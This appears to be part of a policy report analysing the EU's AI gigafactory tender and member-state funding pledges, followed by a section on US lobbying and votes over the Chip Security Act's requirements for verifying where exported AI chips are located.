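| Power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

The chip numbers are minimums. They are measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so a site with newer chips needs fewer. JUPITER, the German machine that EuroHPC uses as its benchmark, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s.

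National governments must at least match what the Union pays, and several states can combine to do it. The Union's contribution can't exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. In a hypothetical example, a large site spends €1 billion on equipment for its first phase and €300 million on the building and grid connection. The Union could pay at most €170 million. If the states matched that exactly, public funding would total €340 million, which is 34 percent of the equipment cost and 26 percent of the combined cost. The consortium would still have to pay for staff and electricity.

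The cap also makes the headline figure hard to reach. For the Union to pay its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on computing equipment. They would also have to pay for the buildings, so private investors would need to supply well over €20 billion.

Only €1 billion of the Union's €5 billion is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the Union's budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states are still negotiating.

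### Eighteen states sign and nine stay out

Eighteen of the 27 member states signed the joint procurement agreement to buy the computing time with EuroHPC. They promised about €3 billion, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites Politico. Germany accounts for about a third of that. It offered €200 million for a large site and had already set aside another €800 million, enough to match the Union's maximum contribution through both phases.

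Portugal, Spain, Italy and Greece each promised €200 million for a large site, and France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each promised €100 million for a medium one. These sums cover only the first phase. If all seven sites expanded with the maximum EU contribution, the states would have to provide at least €5 billion in total. The tender lets them raise their commitments later but can't require them to.

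Ten countries want to host a gigafactory. Lider's *Deset europskih zemalja bori se za sedam AI gigatvornica* lists Finland and the four medium-site countries as candidates for a medium site, and the five countries offering €200 million as candidates for a large one. There are four medium places and three large ones, so at least three countries will lose unless some combine their bids. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, and a Nordic and Baltic consortium wants to spread one project over four countries.

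Losing should hurt less than it did in the contest for the Super Collider. If none of a country's sites wins, the country's commitment lapses and it pays nothing, according to answers that EuroHPC JU published before the call, so entering doesn't oblige it to help fund a facility elsewhere. Its government can still buy computing time from the winners, but doesn't have to.

Finance ministries do lose an unusual amount of control under the agreement. A government has to commit its money before it knows which consortium will win. According to EuroHPC's answers, governments have no role in evaluating or selecting the bids, they must pay wherever in the country the winning site is, and limiting the commitment to a project within a single country would raise legal problems. A government could therefore end up funding a project in a region it would not have chosen.

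However, public payments start only when a site is ready to operate, up to 18 months after the contract, and then continue for five years. Many governments would pay nothing until 2028, when some of the ministers who promised the money will have left office. The delay makes the money easier to promise, though a later government has to raise it.

Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia didn't sign and pledged nothing. Antena 3 attributes this to pressure on national budgets. It also reports that some countries had already invested in smaller AI computing projects and wanted to concentrate on those.

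In a March 2026 letter, the Dutch government explained that the current budget had no room for the necessary commitments. The cabinet also preferred to develop AI infrastructure flexibly, without committing a large sum in advance to gigafactories that might never be built. The worry was sensible because EuroHPC was asking for money before choosing a site, and the Union could guarantee only a fifth of its own contribution.

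The Dutch belong to the LUMI group, so they were not objecting to shared computing in general. EuroHPC JU is also buying a supercomputer for a smaller Dutch project, the AI Factory in Groningen, through the tender *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer*. The Groningen machine gives Dutch ministers a domestic project to point to, for a smaller and more certain sum. If they took that into account, a gigafactory in Germany or France would have offered them little more.

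### Croatia buys time in Poland

Croatia signed without planning to host a site. Its government committed €10 million, half in 2028 and half in 2029, for computing time at the proposed Polish site, Lider reports. Croatian companies, scientists and public bodies would use the machine remotely. The commitment becomes legally binding only if Poland's bid wins.

That condition removes much of what a domestic opponent could complain about. Croatia loses no money if the bid fails, its contribution is fixed, and it doesn't have to find land or electricity for a data centre. But it gets no construction jobs and has no say over which Polish company runs the site.

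Poland also gains, because Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania have together promised €36 million. Private investors may find the Polish bid more attractive because three foreign governments already plan to buy.

The matching rule may reduce what Croatia pays. The four countries have promised €136 million, including Poland's €100 million, but the Union's first-phase contribution to a medium site is €100 million. Under the tender, states in this position are to scale back their contributions by agreement. They can keep the excess to buy more computing time, but it must then follow the Union's state aid rules, which restrict what governments may give to companies. If the four scaled back in proportion, Croatia would pay about €7.4 million and get about 3.7 percent of the computing time that public authorities buy in the first phase.

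Ireland made a similar promise of €10 million for a site in France. Lithuania's share of the Polish bid is only €1 million. Such small pledges add countries to the list without adding much money, so the count of 18 signatories overstates how widely governments have accepted the cost.

### Companies doubt the business case

Governments and the Union cover only part of the cost, so the gigafactories also need companies that expect to make money from them. The Commission expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals covering 60 locations, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The proposals showed plenty of early interest, but they cost very little to make and committed nobody to building anything.

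Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports the doubts of three unnamed participants in the application process. Their main concern was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own AI models. They also worried that the public share would be smaller than promised and that the money for the second phase might never arrive. Bidders have an interest in complaining while the terms can still change, but the tender supports their concern about funding. It requires a plan for the full-size site, while the Union's contribution to the expansion is only an estimate.

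The report is less reliable on other details. It says public funding covers only the chips, but the tender's definition of equipment also includes storage, networking, dedicated cooling and system software. It also says sites must divide their capacity equally between training models and running them. The tender's split is instead between development tools and ready-made AI services, and it applies only to the time that public authorities buy. A consortium can sell the rest of its capacity for whatever uses its customers want.

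Named companies have been cautious too. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a joint bid but remains wary of the economics. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that České Radiokomunikace, the company behind the Czech bid, is already building a data centre near Prague that will operate whether or not the bid wins. The company can therefore wait for better terms. If it wins, the Union might partly be paying for capacity that would have been built anyway, although the site would have to grow to qualify as a gigafactory.

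None of these companies is campaigning against the programme. A firm that dislikes the terms can decline to bid, which takes far less effort than lobbying. But if enough firms decline, the governments will have nothing to buy.

### The 12 November deadline

Bids were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC extended the deadline before that date. The first extension, to 3 December, came after nobody had submitted a bid, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That report appeared three weeks before the original deadline, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the absence of bids alone is weak evidence of a lack of interest.

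On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and said that the member states had asked for it. So more than three months after 18 governments had signed, some still lacked the domestic approval they needed to fund their pledges.

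The large sites kept the December date at first, but at the end of November EuroHPC extended it to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The medium sites were waiting for governments, and more time may be enough for a parliament to finish its budget. But it won't create customers for the large sites, which were waiting for companies.

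Repeated delays can also put off the firms that do want to take part. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional and that Europe needed action, not more paperwork. The Commission still expects to pick winners in early 2027, and Virkkunen hopes projects will start within a year.

The delay hasn't made hosting less popular with politicians, who can campaign on a site long before anyone knows whether it will have enough customers. In October, five weeks before a general election, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said again that he was convinced the country would get one of the first gigafactories. The Spanish bid includes the national and Catalan governments, Telefónica and Banco Santander.

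### American chips in a European facility

The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way to make Europe less dependent on the United States, but the chips will come from American companies (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware. A legislator who voted for European independence might reasonably ask why so much of the money is going to companies in California.

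The tender has other rules meant to protect European control. A company under European control must lead each consortium, and the site must keep its operational data inside the Union and beyond the reach of foreign law. Each bid should include a plan to run European-controlled software within four years of opening. European chips are optional, and the scoring rewards the most advanced hardware, which for now is mostly American.

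These rules can make it harder for an American court to get data from a gigafactory, but they can't make an American company deliver the next generation of chips or stop the American government from restricting their export. This limit matters most in the second phase, when a medium site would have to triple its capacity. LUMI has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since its processors come from AMD.

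American cloud companies can also participate by renting large blocks of capacity and selling services from them to their own customers, with an exemption from some of the sovereignty rules. This gives firms that might have fought subsidised competition a reason to join instead. Their participation also weakens the argument for the subsidy, because European taxpayers could be supporting a gigafactory whose biggest tenant is American.

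A public body at each site will monitor who uses it. The body must approve major changes of ownership and access for foreign customers who might raise security concerns. The screening covers the entire facility, including any capacity that an American cloud company rents. This oversight is the closest the programme comes to shared control, and it is fairly mild. A consortium has to explain who its customers are, but nobody tells it which models it may train.

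### The neighbours

A government that pledges money for a gigafactory may still need a town to permit the building and a grid operator to connect it. Neighbours have had little to oppose so far, because EuroHPC hasn't selected any sites and some bidders haven't settled on theirs. TelecomTV reports that the Nordic and Baltic consortium has chosen Oulu in Finland, Valmiera in Latvia and the Tallinn area in Estonia, but is still looking for a site in Sweden. The lack of a well-known protest movement against the gigafactories is therefore poor evidence that local people would accept one.

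Kajaani was an unusually easy place to build. LUMI occupies part of a former paper mill that already had a strong grid connection, and the town had lost many jobs when the mill closed. The machine runs on hydropower, and its waste heat warms local homes. It draws only about 7 megawatts, while a large gigafactory would need at least 150 for computing. At that level, the gigafactory would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as roughly 375,000 homes using 3,500 kilowatt-hours each.

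Disputes over ordinary data centres give a better idea of what a site that size might face. Most available counts are American. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between late March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion in roughly the previous eleven months. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead. The energy news outlet Heatmap counted only cancellations and found at least 25 after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

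In Tucson, Arizona, residents objected to the water and electricity that a data centre called Project Blue would use. Its developer promised to invest $3.6 billion but to create only about 180 permanent jobs. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given it access to city water. The developer went ahead with the project outside the city limits instead, using a cooling system that needs much less water.

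Land was the main issue in Prince William County, Virginia, where developers wanted to build dozens of data centres next to a Civil War battlefield. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge cancelled the county's approval because the county hadn't given the public proper notice. A procedural mistake like this can let a small group of neighbours block a project as effectively as a hostile council could.

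In Ireland the national grid has been a bigger obstacle than local planning. Data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator set terms for new connections, including requiring large data centres to provide enough generation or storage to cover their own demand. Buying computing time in France gives Ireland the capacity without the extra load on its grid, whether or not that was the government's reason.

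A Tucson resident's complaint about a data centre's water use would be the same whether the centre belonged to a local company, a foreign one or 18 governments. So would complaints about electricity prices, noise, lost farmland and the small number of permanent jobs. A government can respond with a better site, a different cooling system or money for the town, none of which requires changing an international agreement.

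Other objections exist only because the facility is shared. The Dutch worried about reserving money for sites that might never be built. A host government can't choose the winner itself, and Croatian taxpayers help pay for a building in Poland. Better cooling wouldn't resolve these objections, which come from ministries and legislatures.

The two sorts of complaint could combine, with opponents asking why their town should supply electricity for users in other countries. Kajaani has done this for years, but at a twentieth of the power, and it had a disused mill to fill. A town with an overloaded grid might well be less willing.

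### Why staying out is so easy

The nine governments that pledged nothing still contribute, because the Union's share comes from a budget that all 27 members fund. Their companies can rent capacity from a gigafactory as ordinary customers, and if EuroHPC distributes its computing time as it does on LUMI, their researchers will be able to apply for some of it. They give up the chance to host a gigafactory, a guaranteed national share and a place in the joint purchase. By Olson's reasoning, a government that can get much of the benefit without paying extra has a good reason to let others pay.

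A government that actually opposed the gigafactories would have stronger options. The long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state and the consent of the European Parliament, so any of the nine could in theory hold up the €4 billion for the second phase. But a government seems very unlikely to block seven years of farm and regional spending over data centres. A more likely threat is that countries wanting a smaller overall budget will get their way, and the gigafactories will lose money along with many other programmes, without any minister having to criticise them.

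The participating states also have advantages that rival powers lack. They share a budget, so they don't have to negotiate every contribution from scratch. They trade in a single market, so a Croatian company can buy services from a Polish site without a special agreement. They also have a common court to enforce the Union's rules. The United States and China would have to create substitutes for all of this before they could run a shared facility.

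The gigafactory programme also requires much less of governments than some proposals for international AI compute. No government has to hand over chips it already owns, accept a limit on training or let a rival inspect its laboratories. A country that dislikes the arrangement can keep its money and build its own data centre. The programme is therefore a good test of whether governments will pay for computing power in another country, but not of whether they would give up control of their own.

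## Lobbying and voting records: the fight over tracking exported AI chips

Congress has argued for more than a year and a half about how to check where AI chips are. The Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced chips sold abroad, so that buyers can't quietly pass them on to China. With bill texts, industry letters and a committee vote on record, this is probably the best-documented domestic fight over verifying AI hardware. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill.

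The act is an American export rule, still far from an international agreement. It does not limit what a laboratory trains, so legislators can support it without accepting the exposure that a treaty would bring. The record is more useful for studying the companies than the legislators, because a treaty would cover the same chips and later events have tested some of the companies' objections.

Bill texts and votes are the most reliable evidence. American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent on lobbying each quarter and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but not which side the company took or how much it spent on each bill. Accounts of private meetings are less reliable because they come from people who want the bill to pass or fail.

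### What the bill requires and forbids

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.

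Commerce would then study stronger measures, including workload verification and ways to change how an illegally obtained chip works. It would have to require any measures it found appropriate.

The deadlines soon became longer. A marked-up draft of 15 July 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), replaced 180 days with one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which matters because an audit can help secure a chip without anyone adding anything to it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026:

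| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic check | 180 days | One year |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
| Deadline for reporting duties | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger measures | Due within one year | Due within two years |
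| Measures that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them within two more years | Commerce may require them within two more years |

If the president signed the March version at the end of December 2026, the basic check could start as late as the end of 2027. Stronger measures might not arrive until the end of 2030, if they arrive at all. Commerce could act before either date.

The March version also lets Commerce choose among methods, including on-site audits, company statements and signals that show roughly where a chip is. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which might give a smuggler time to prepare. That worry seems reasonable. In one American prosecution, the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip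 Security Act*. An auditor who only counted boxes could miss the swap.

The revised bill rules out the most controversial measure, a kill switch that would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch". Cotton's original text had no such clause, and its study of ways to alter stolen chips came fairly close to the idea. Supporters now call the kill switch a myth, but it was a sensible worry in May 2025.

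In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published another version as a proposed amendment to the House defence bill. It kept the one-year deadline and the requirement for "reliable verification". The final wording was still private on 4 December. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote that the act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and that the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. If that is accurate, a company may be able to comply by carefully counting its chips, without using location signals.

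### How a signal can rule out China

Satellite positioning works badly for tracking chips because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Most supporters prefer to measure delay. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server records how long the exchange took.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore sends it a signal and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A radio link could carry the signal at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would extend the limit to 1,500 kilometres. Mainland China is farther away than that, so the chip isn't there.

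The owner can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, and a delay only makes the chip look farther away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critical analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that smugglers could use artificial delays to fool the system. Delays could cause confusion, but they couldn't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. To do that, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it on a machine near the server, or forge the reply some other way.

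A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, however. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or the network might be busy. CSIS also points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no outside connection, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling either. In these cases, someone has to inspect the site in person.

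Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a chip to reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China, assuming the signal travels through fibre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That would require a nearby server and a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for the equipment to process the message.

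Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet without anyone moving it. Congress and the Commerce Department have been addressing this through separate rules on remote access.

### How the industry lobbied

In July 2025, two months after Cotton introduced his bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress passed anything, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The softened draft dates from the same month, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines. The timing fits, but nothing in the draft shows who asked for the change.

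In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement published in August, Nvidia argued that a hidden way into its chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. The statement didn't name the Chip Security Act. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* notes that it came days after Chinese regulators began questioning Nvidia about possible tracking features. The company therefore probably had Chinese customers in mind as well as Congress.

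Nvidia fought much more openly against another bill, the GAIN AI Act, and the White House backed its campaign. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft, a major buyer of these chips, publicly supported it. The Senate included the measure in its 2025 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that December.

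Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who championed the GAIN AI Act, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The amount may be roughly right as a total for Nvidia's lobbying, but a disclosure couldn't show that all of it went toward fighting one bill. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States in 2025. Eastland reports that at the hearing with Banks a year later, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies and that he didn't recall the remark or know the bill's details.

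Nvidia's different approaches to the two bills fit Olson's reasoning fairly well. The GAIN AI Act could have directly reduced Nvidia's sales, so the company had a strong reason to fund its own campaign. Tracking threatened Nvidia less directly, and trade associations did most of the public arguing over it. In 2025 CSIS found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the Chip Security Act.

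The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote again in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The day before the committee met, *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged members to back the bill. The committee approved it on 26 March. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote.

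No member voted against the bill in the recorded vote, despite two letters from an important American industry. The approved bill had later deadlines, more ways to comply and less automatic follow-up than the original. The companies may have got much of what they wanted before the vote, so the vote alone is a poor measure of their influence.

### Is tracking feasible?

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was a physicist who designed chips before he entered Congress. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia staff had privately contradicted the association. During technical discussions they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

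Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that location verification through software was "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays.

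The association could still be right about something narrower. Finding chips is much easier when their owner wants to know where they are than when the owner is hiding them. Skye Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the tool would do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to use it. A mandate would fix that, but it would also give smugglers a reason to attack the software, which nobody has tested at scale against determined attackers.

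The associations wanted companies to validate tracking globally before Congress required it. Supporters reply that this is circular, since nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. As a compromise, Commerce could stage the rollout, starting with the countries where smuggling is worst and comparing the tracking signals with physical inspections.

The timetable was a stronger objection to the first version of the bill. CSIS says major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, which makes the 180-day deadline look impossible. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies chip tracking, estimated that a software approach might take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The one-year deadline leaves some room for error if software is enough, but not if Commerce wants new hardware.

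### Would it make the chips less secure?

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the American government introduced in 1993 that gave officials a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly warns that location checks could weaken the systems that run on the chips.

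The comparison with Clipper is weak for the kind of check most supporters have in mind. A delay check measures how long a reply takes, and it doesn't need to read the owner's data or be able to turn the chip off. In its August statement, Nvidia accepted monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, and Fleet Intelligence shows that the company is willing to sell it.

Any software that communicates with an outside server still gives hackers something extra to attack, and a government hospital or military contractor might not want it. The bill lets sites without network connections rely on audits or company certifications instead.

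Nvidia's insistence on user control makes enforcement harder, though. When the manufacturer has less control over the software, customers have less reason to fear it, but smugglers can switch it off more easily. One solution would be to let customers switch the software off but treat a missing report as grounds for an inspection. Customers would then have to let inspectors into their buildings, and some might prefer the software.

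### Would foreign customers leave?

CSIS warns that governments may distrust chips that report to an American company and buy from suppliers they consider more neutral. It compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland cancelling or reconsidering purchases of American F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns about American control of the software. It also notes that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

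The F-35 comparison shows that such worries can affect a purchase, but those governments also worried about cost and could choose other jets. A company that wants the best AI chips has fewer alternatives. CSIS suggests that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from being seen as neutral, but it doesn't name a product that could replace Nvidia's.

Supporters argue that tracking would increase exports because Washington could safely allow chip sales to countries it now considers risky. Cotton's bill asked the Commerce Department to recommend looser controls for tracked chips but didn't require it to loosen them. The argument became more convincing in November 2026, when the department restricted shipments to several Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian data centre owner who dislikes tracking might still prefer a tracked chip to none.

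Accepting tracking in exchange for access to chips would benefit both buyers and the US government if the government kept its side of the bargain. A buyer that accepted tracking and lost access anyway would gain nothing, and other buyers would see that they had less reason to accept it.

### How much would it cost?

The best available estimates of the cost of tracking chips are low. Transformer reports that a firmware update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both estimates come from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. CSIS gives the same numbers, so its estimate probably isn't independent.

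Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. Even the higher estimate of the servers' cost is about half a percent of that. The servers would also cost little compared with designing a leading AI chip, which CSIS puts at $500 million or more.

The estimates leave out lawyers, audits and the staff who would have to investigate false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system tracks a million chips and wrongly flags one in a thousand each month. Investigating those 12,000 false alarms a year at $2,000 each would cost $24 million, about twice the highest estimate for the servers. Nvidia could afford this, but a smaller chipmaker would find it harder.

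Tracking could also reduce a company's revenue by preventing sales to smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". This motive is hard to test because no company is likely to say that it opposes the bill to protect revenue from smuggling.

### Who would make money from tracking

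Companies that sell location checks would gain most directly if Commerce required them. Lucid Computing, an American start-up, offers software that verifies where AI chips are. Its market would be much larger under such a requirement, but much smaller if Commerce accepted the chipmakers' own tools. Cloud companies could also gain by renting out the servers that send the signals used in the checks. A demonstration on H100 chips used Google's cloud, according to Transformer.

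Nvidia could benefit too. Its existing Fleet Intelligence might need only modest changes to comply, while a smaller chipmaker would have to build or buy something similar. A rule that accepts "inventory monitoring" would suit Nvidia better than one that requires an independent check.

The large American cloud companies may be able to comply with the bill more easily than their foreign competitors. One way to comply is to provide a certification from a company that is headquartered in the United States and keeps secure control of the chips. Microsoft could use that option for its data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company might have to accept audits or tracking software. This may help explain why the big cloud companies haven't led a public campaign against the bill.

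### The turn in November and December 2026

By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers both. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text. Three chip measures were at stake: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips; and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

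The Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, said on 9 November that he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported two days later that the Senate version already contained all three provisions.

The new members don't take their seats until January, so the election didn't change any votes on this year's bill, the Chip Security Act. But a company that defeated the Act in December could face a less friendly House a few weeks later, along with a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in the new year. Under Foster's bill, a powerful chip would need a licence to operate and a check before it could connect.

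Media reports linked Huang to a woman whom American intelligence had reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned, then returned as chief executive 11 days later with President Trump's help. Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren cited the scandal in a joint call to pass the AI Overwatch Act. Three congressional committees arranged to question Huang in private, two days before a public Senate hearing.

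Nvidia began making concessions. Its board set up a committee to oversee export controls. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes an earlier Nvidia statement: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

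Nvidia hasn't strictly contradicted itself, because the new rule isn't a secret device. The rule is also fairly limited. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, about as many as one large European gigafactory would have after expansion. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the rule leaves out American cloud companies, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that refuses.

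The change began earlier than the announcement suggests. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia was already requiring Southeast Asian companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to chips, so Nvidia could encourage tracking without a law.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three measures to the defence bill. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, House and Senate leaders had already agreed and Scott's was the last approval needed. He gave it shortly before opening the public hearing with Huang. Scott could have been a serious obstacle because Cotton's bill had gone to his committee in May 2025.

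By 4 December the defence bill had not passed and its final text had not been released. It was likely to pass eventually, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but the White House could still ask for changes to the chip measures, which Trump had not publicly endorsed. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had already won a late concession. The Match Act would now let it service restricted equipment in China with American permission, while an earlier version would have banned the work outright.

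### Why the opposition gave way

The scandal is the most obvious explanation, and it probably made siding with Nvidia harder for senators. But the House committee had approved the Chip Security Act more than seven months earlier, with no recorded votes against it. The scandal may have persuaded the last few people who could block the bill, or it may only have led them to act sooner. Because the negotiations were private, there is no good way to tell which.

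Evidence of smuggling better explains the earlier events. In 2025 Huang claimed there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. A week before the committee's vote in March 2026, prosecutors announced an indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, a server company, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Another case followed the day before the vote. These cases made it hard for members to argue that smuggling wasn't a real problem.

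The scale of the smuggling is less certain. Supporters of tracking cite an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion in purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation and denies wrongdoing. Neither the 2024 estimate nor the $13.4 million figure is a reliable count, and the lower figure doesn't show that little smuggling took place, because smugglers hide their shipments.

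Better technology also helped, because it was harder to call tracking infeasible once Nvidia was selling software that did some of it. This can't explain the bill's early support, since the bill already had 30 cosponsors in 2025, according to *Moolenaar*, a statement by the chairman of the House Select Committee on China. The technology may have mattered more to Nvidia, which could offer Congress an existing product.

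The defence bill let the sponsors avoid a separate vote and made a presidential veto less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. But the Senate's 2025 defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, and Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop it.

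By late 2026 Nvidia also had less reason to keep lobbying. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to an August company statement cited by The Standard, and it had told investors not to expect any revenue from China. Resistance was also becoming a financial risk, as the credit rating agency S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's rating, partly because of the smuggling allegations and stricter export controls.

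The bill was probably easy to support mainly because it was aimed at China. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, presented it as part of "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Warren, who disagrees with Mast about most things, wanted a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States". Both could promise to restrain China without asking American data centres to report anything about their own chips. A foreign target wasn't enough by itself to make a bill easy to support. The GAIN AI Act was also aimed at China, but it would have interfered with Nvidia's sales.

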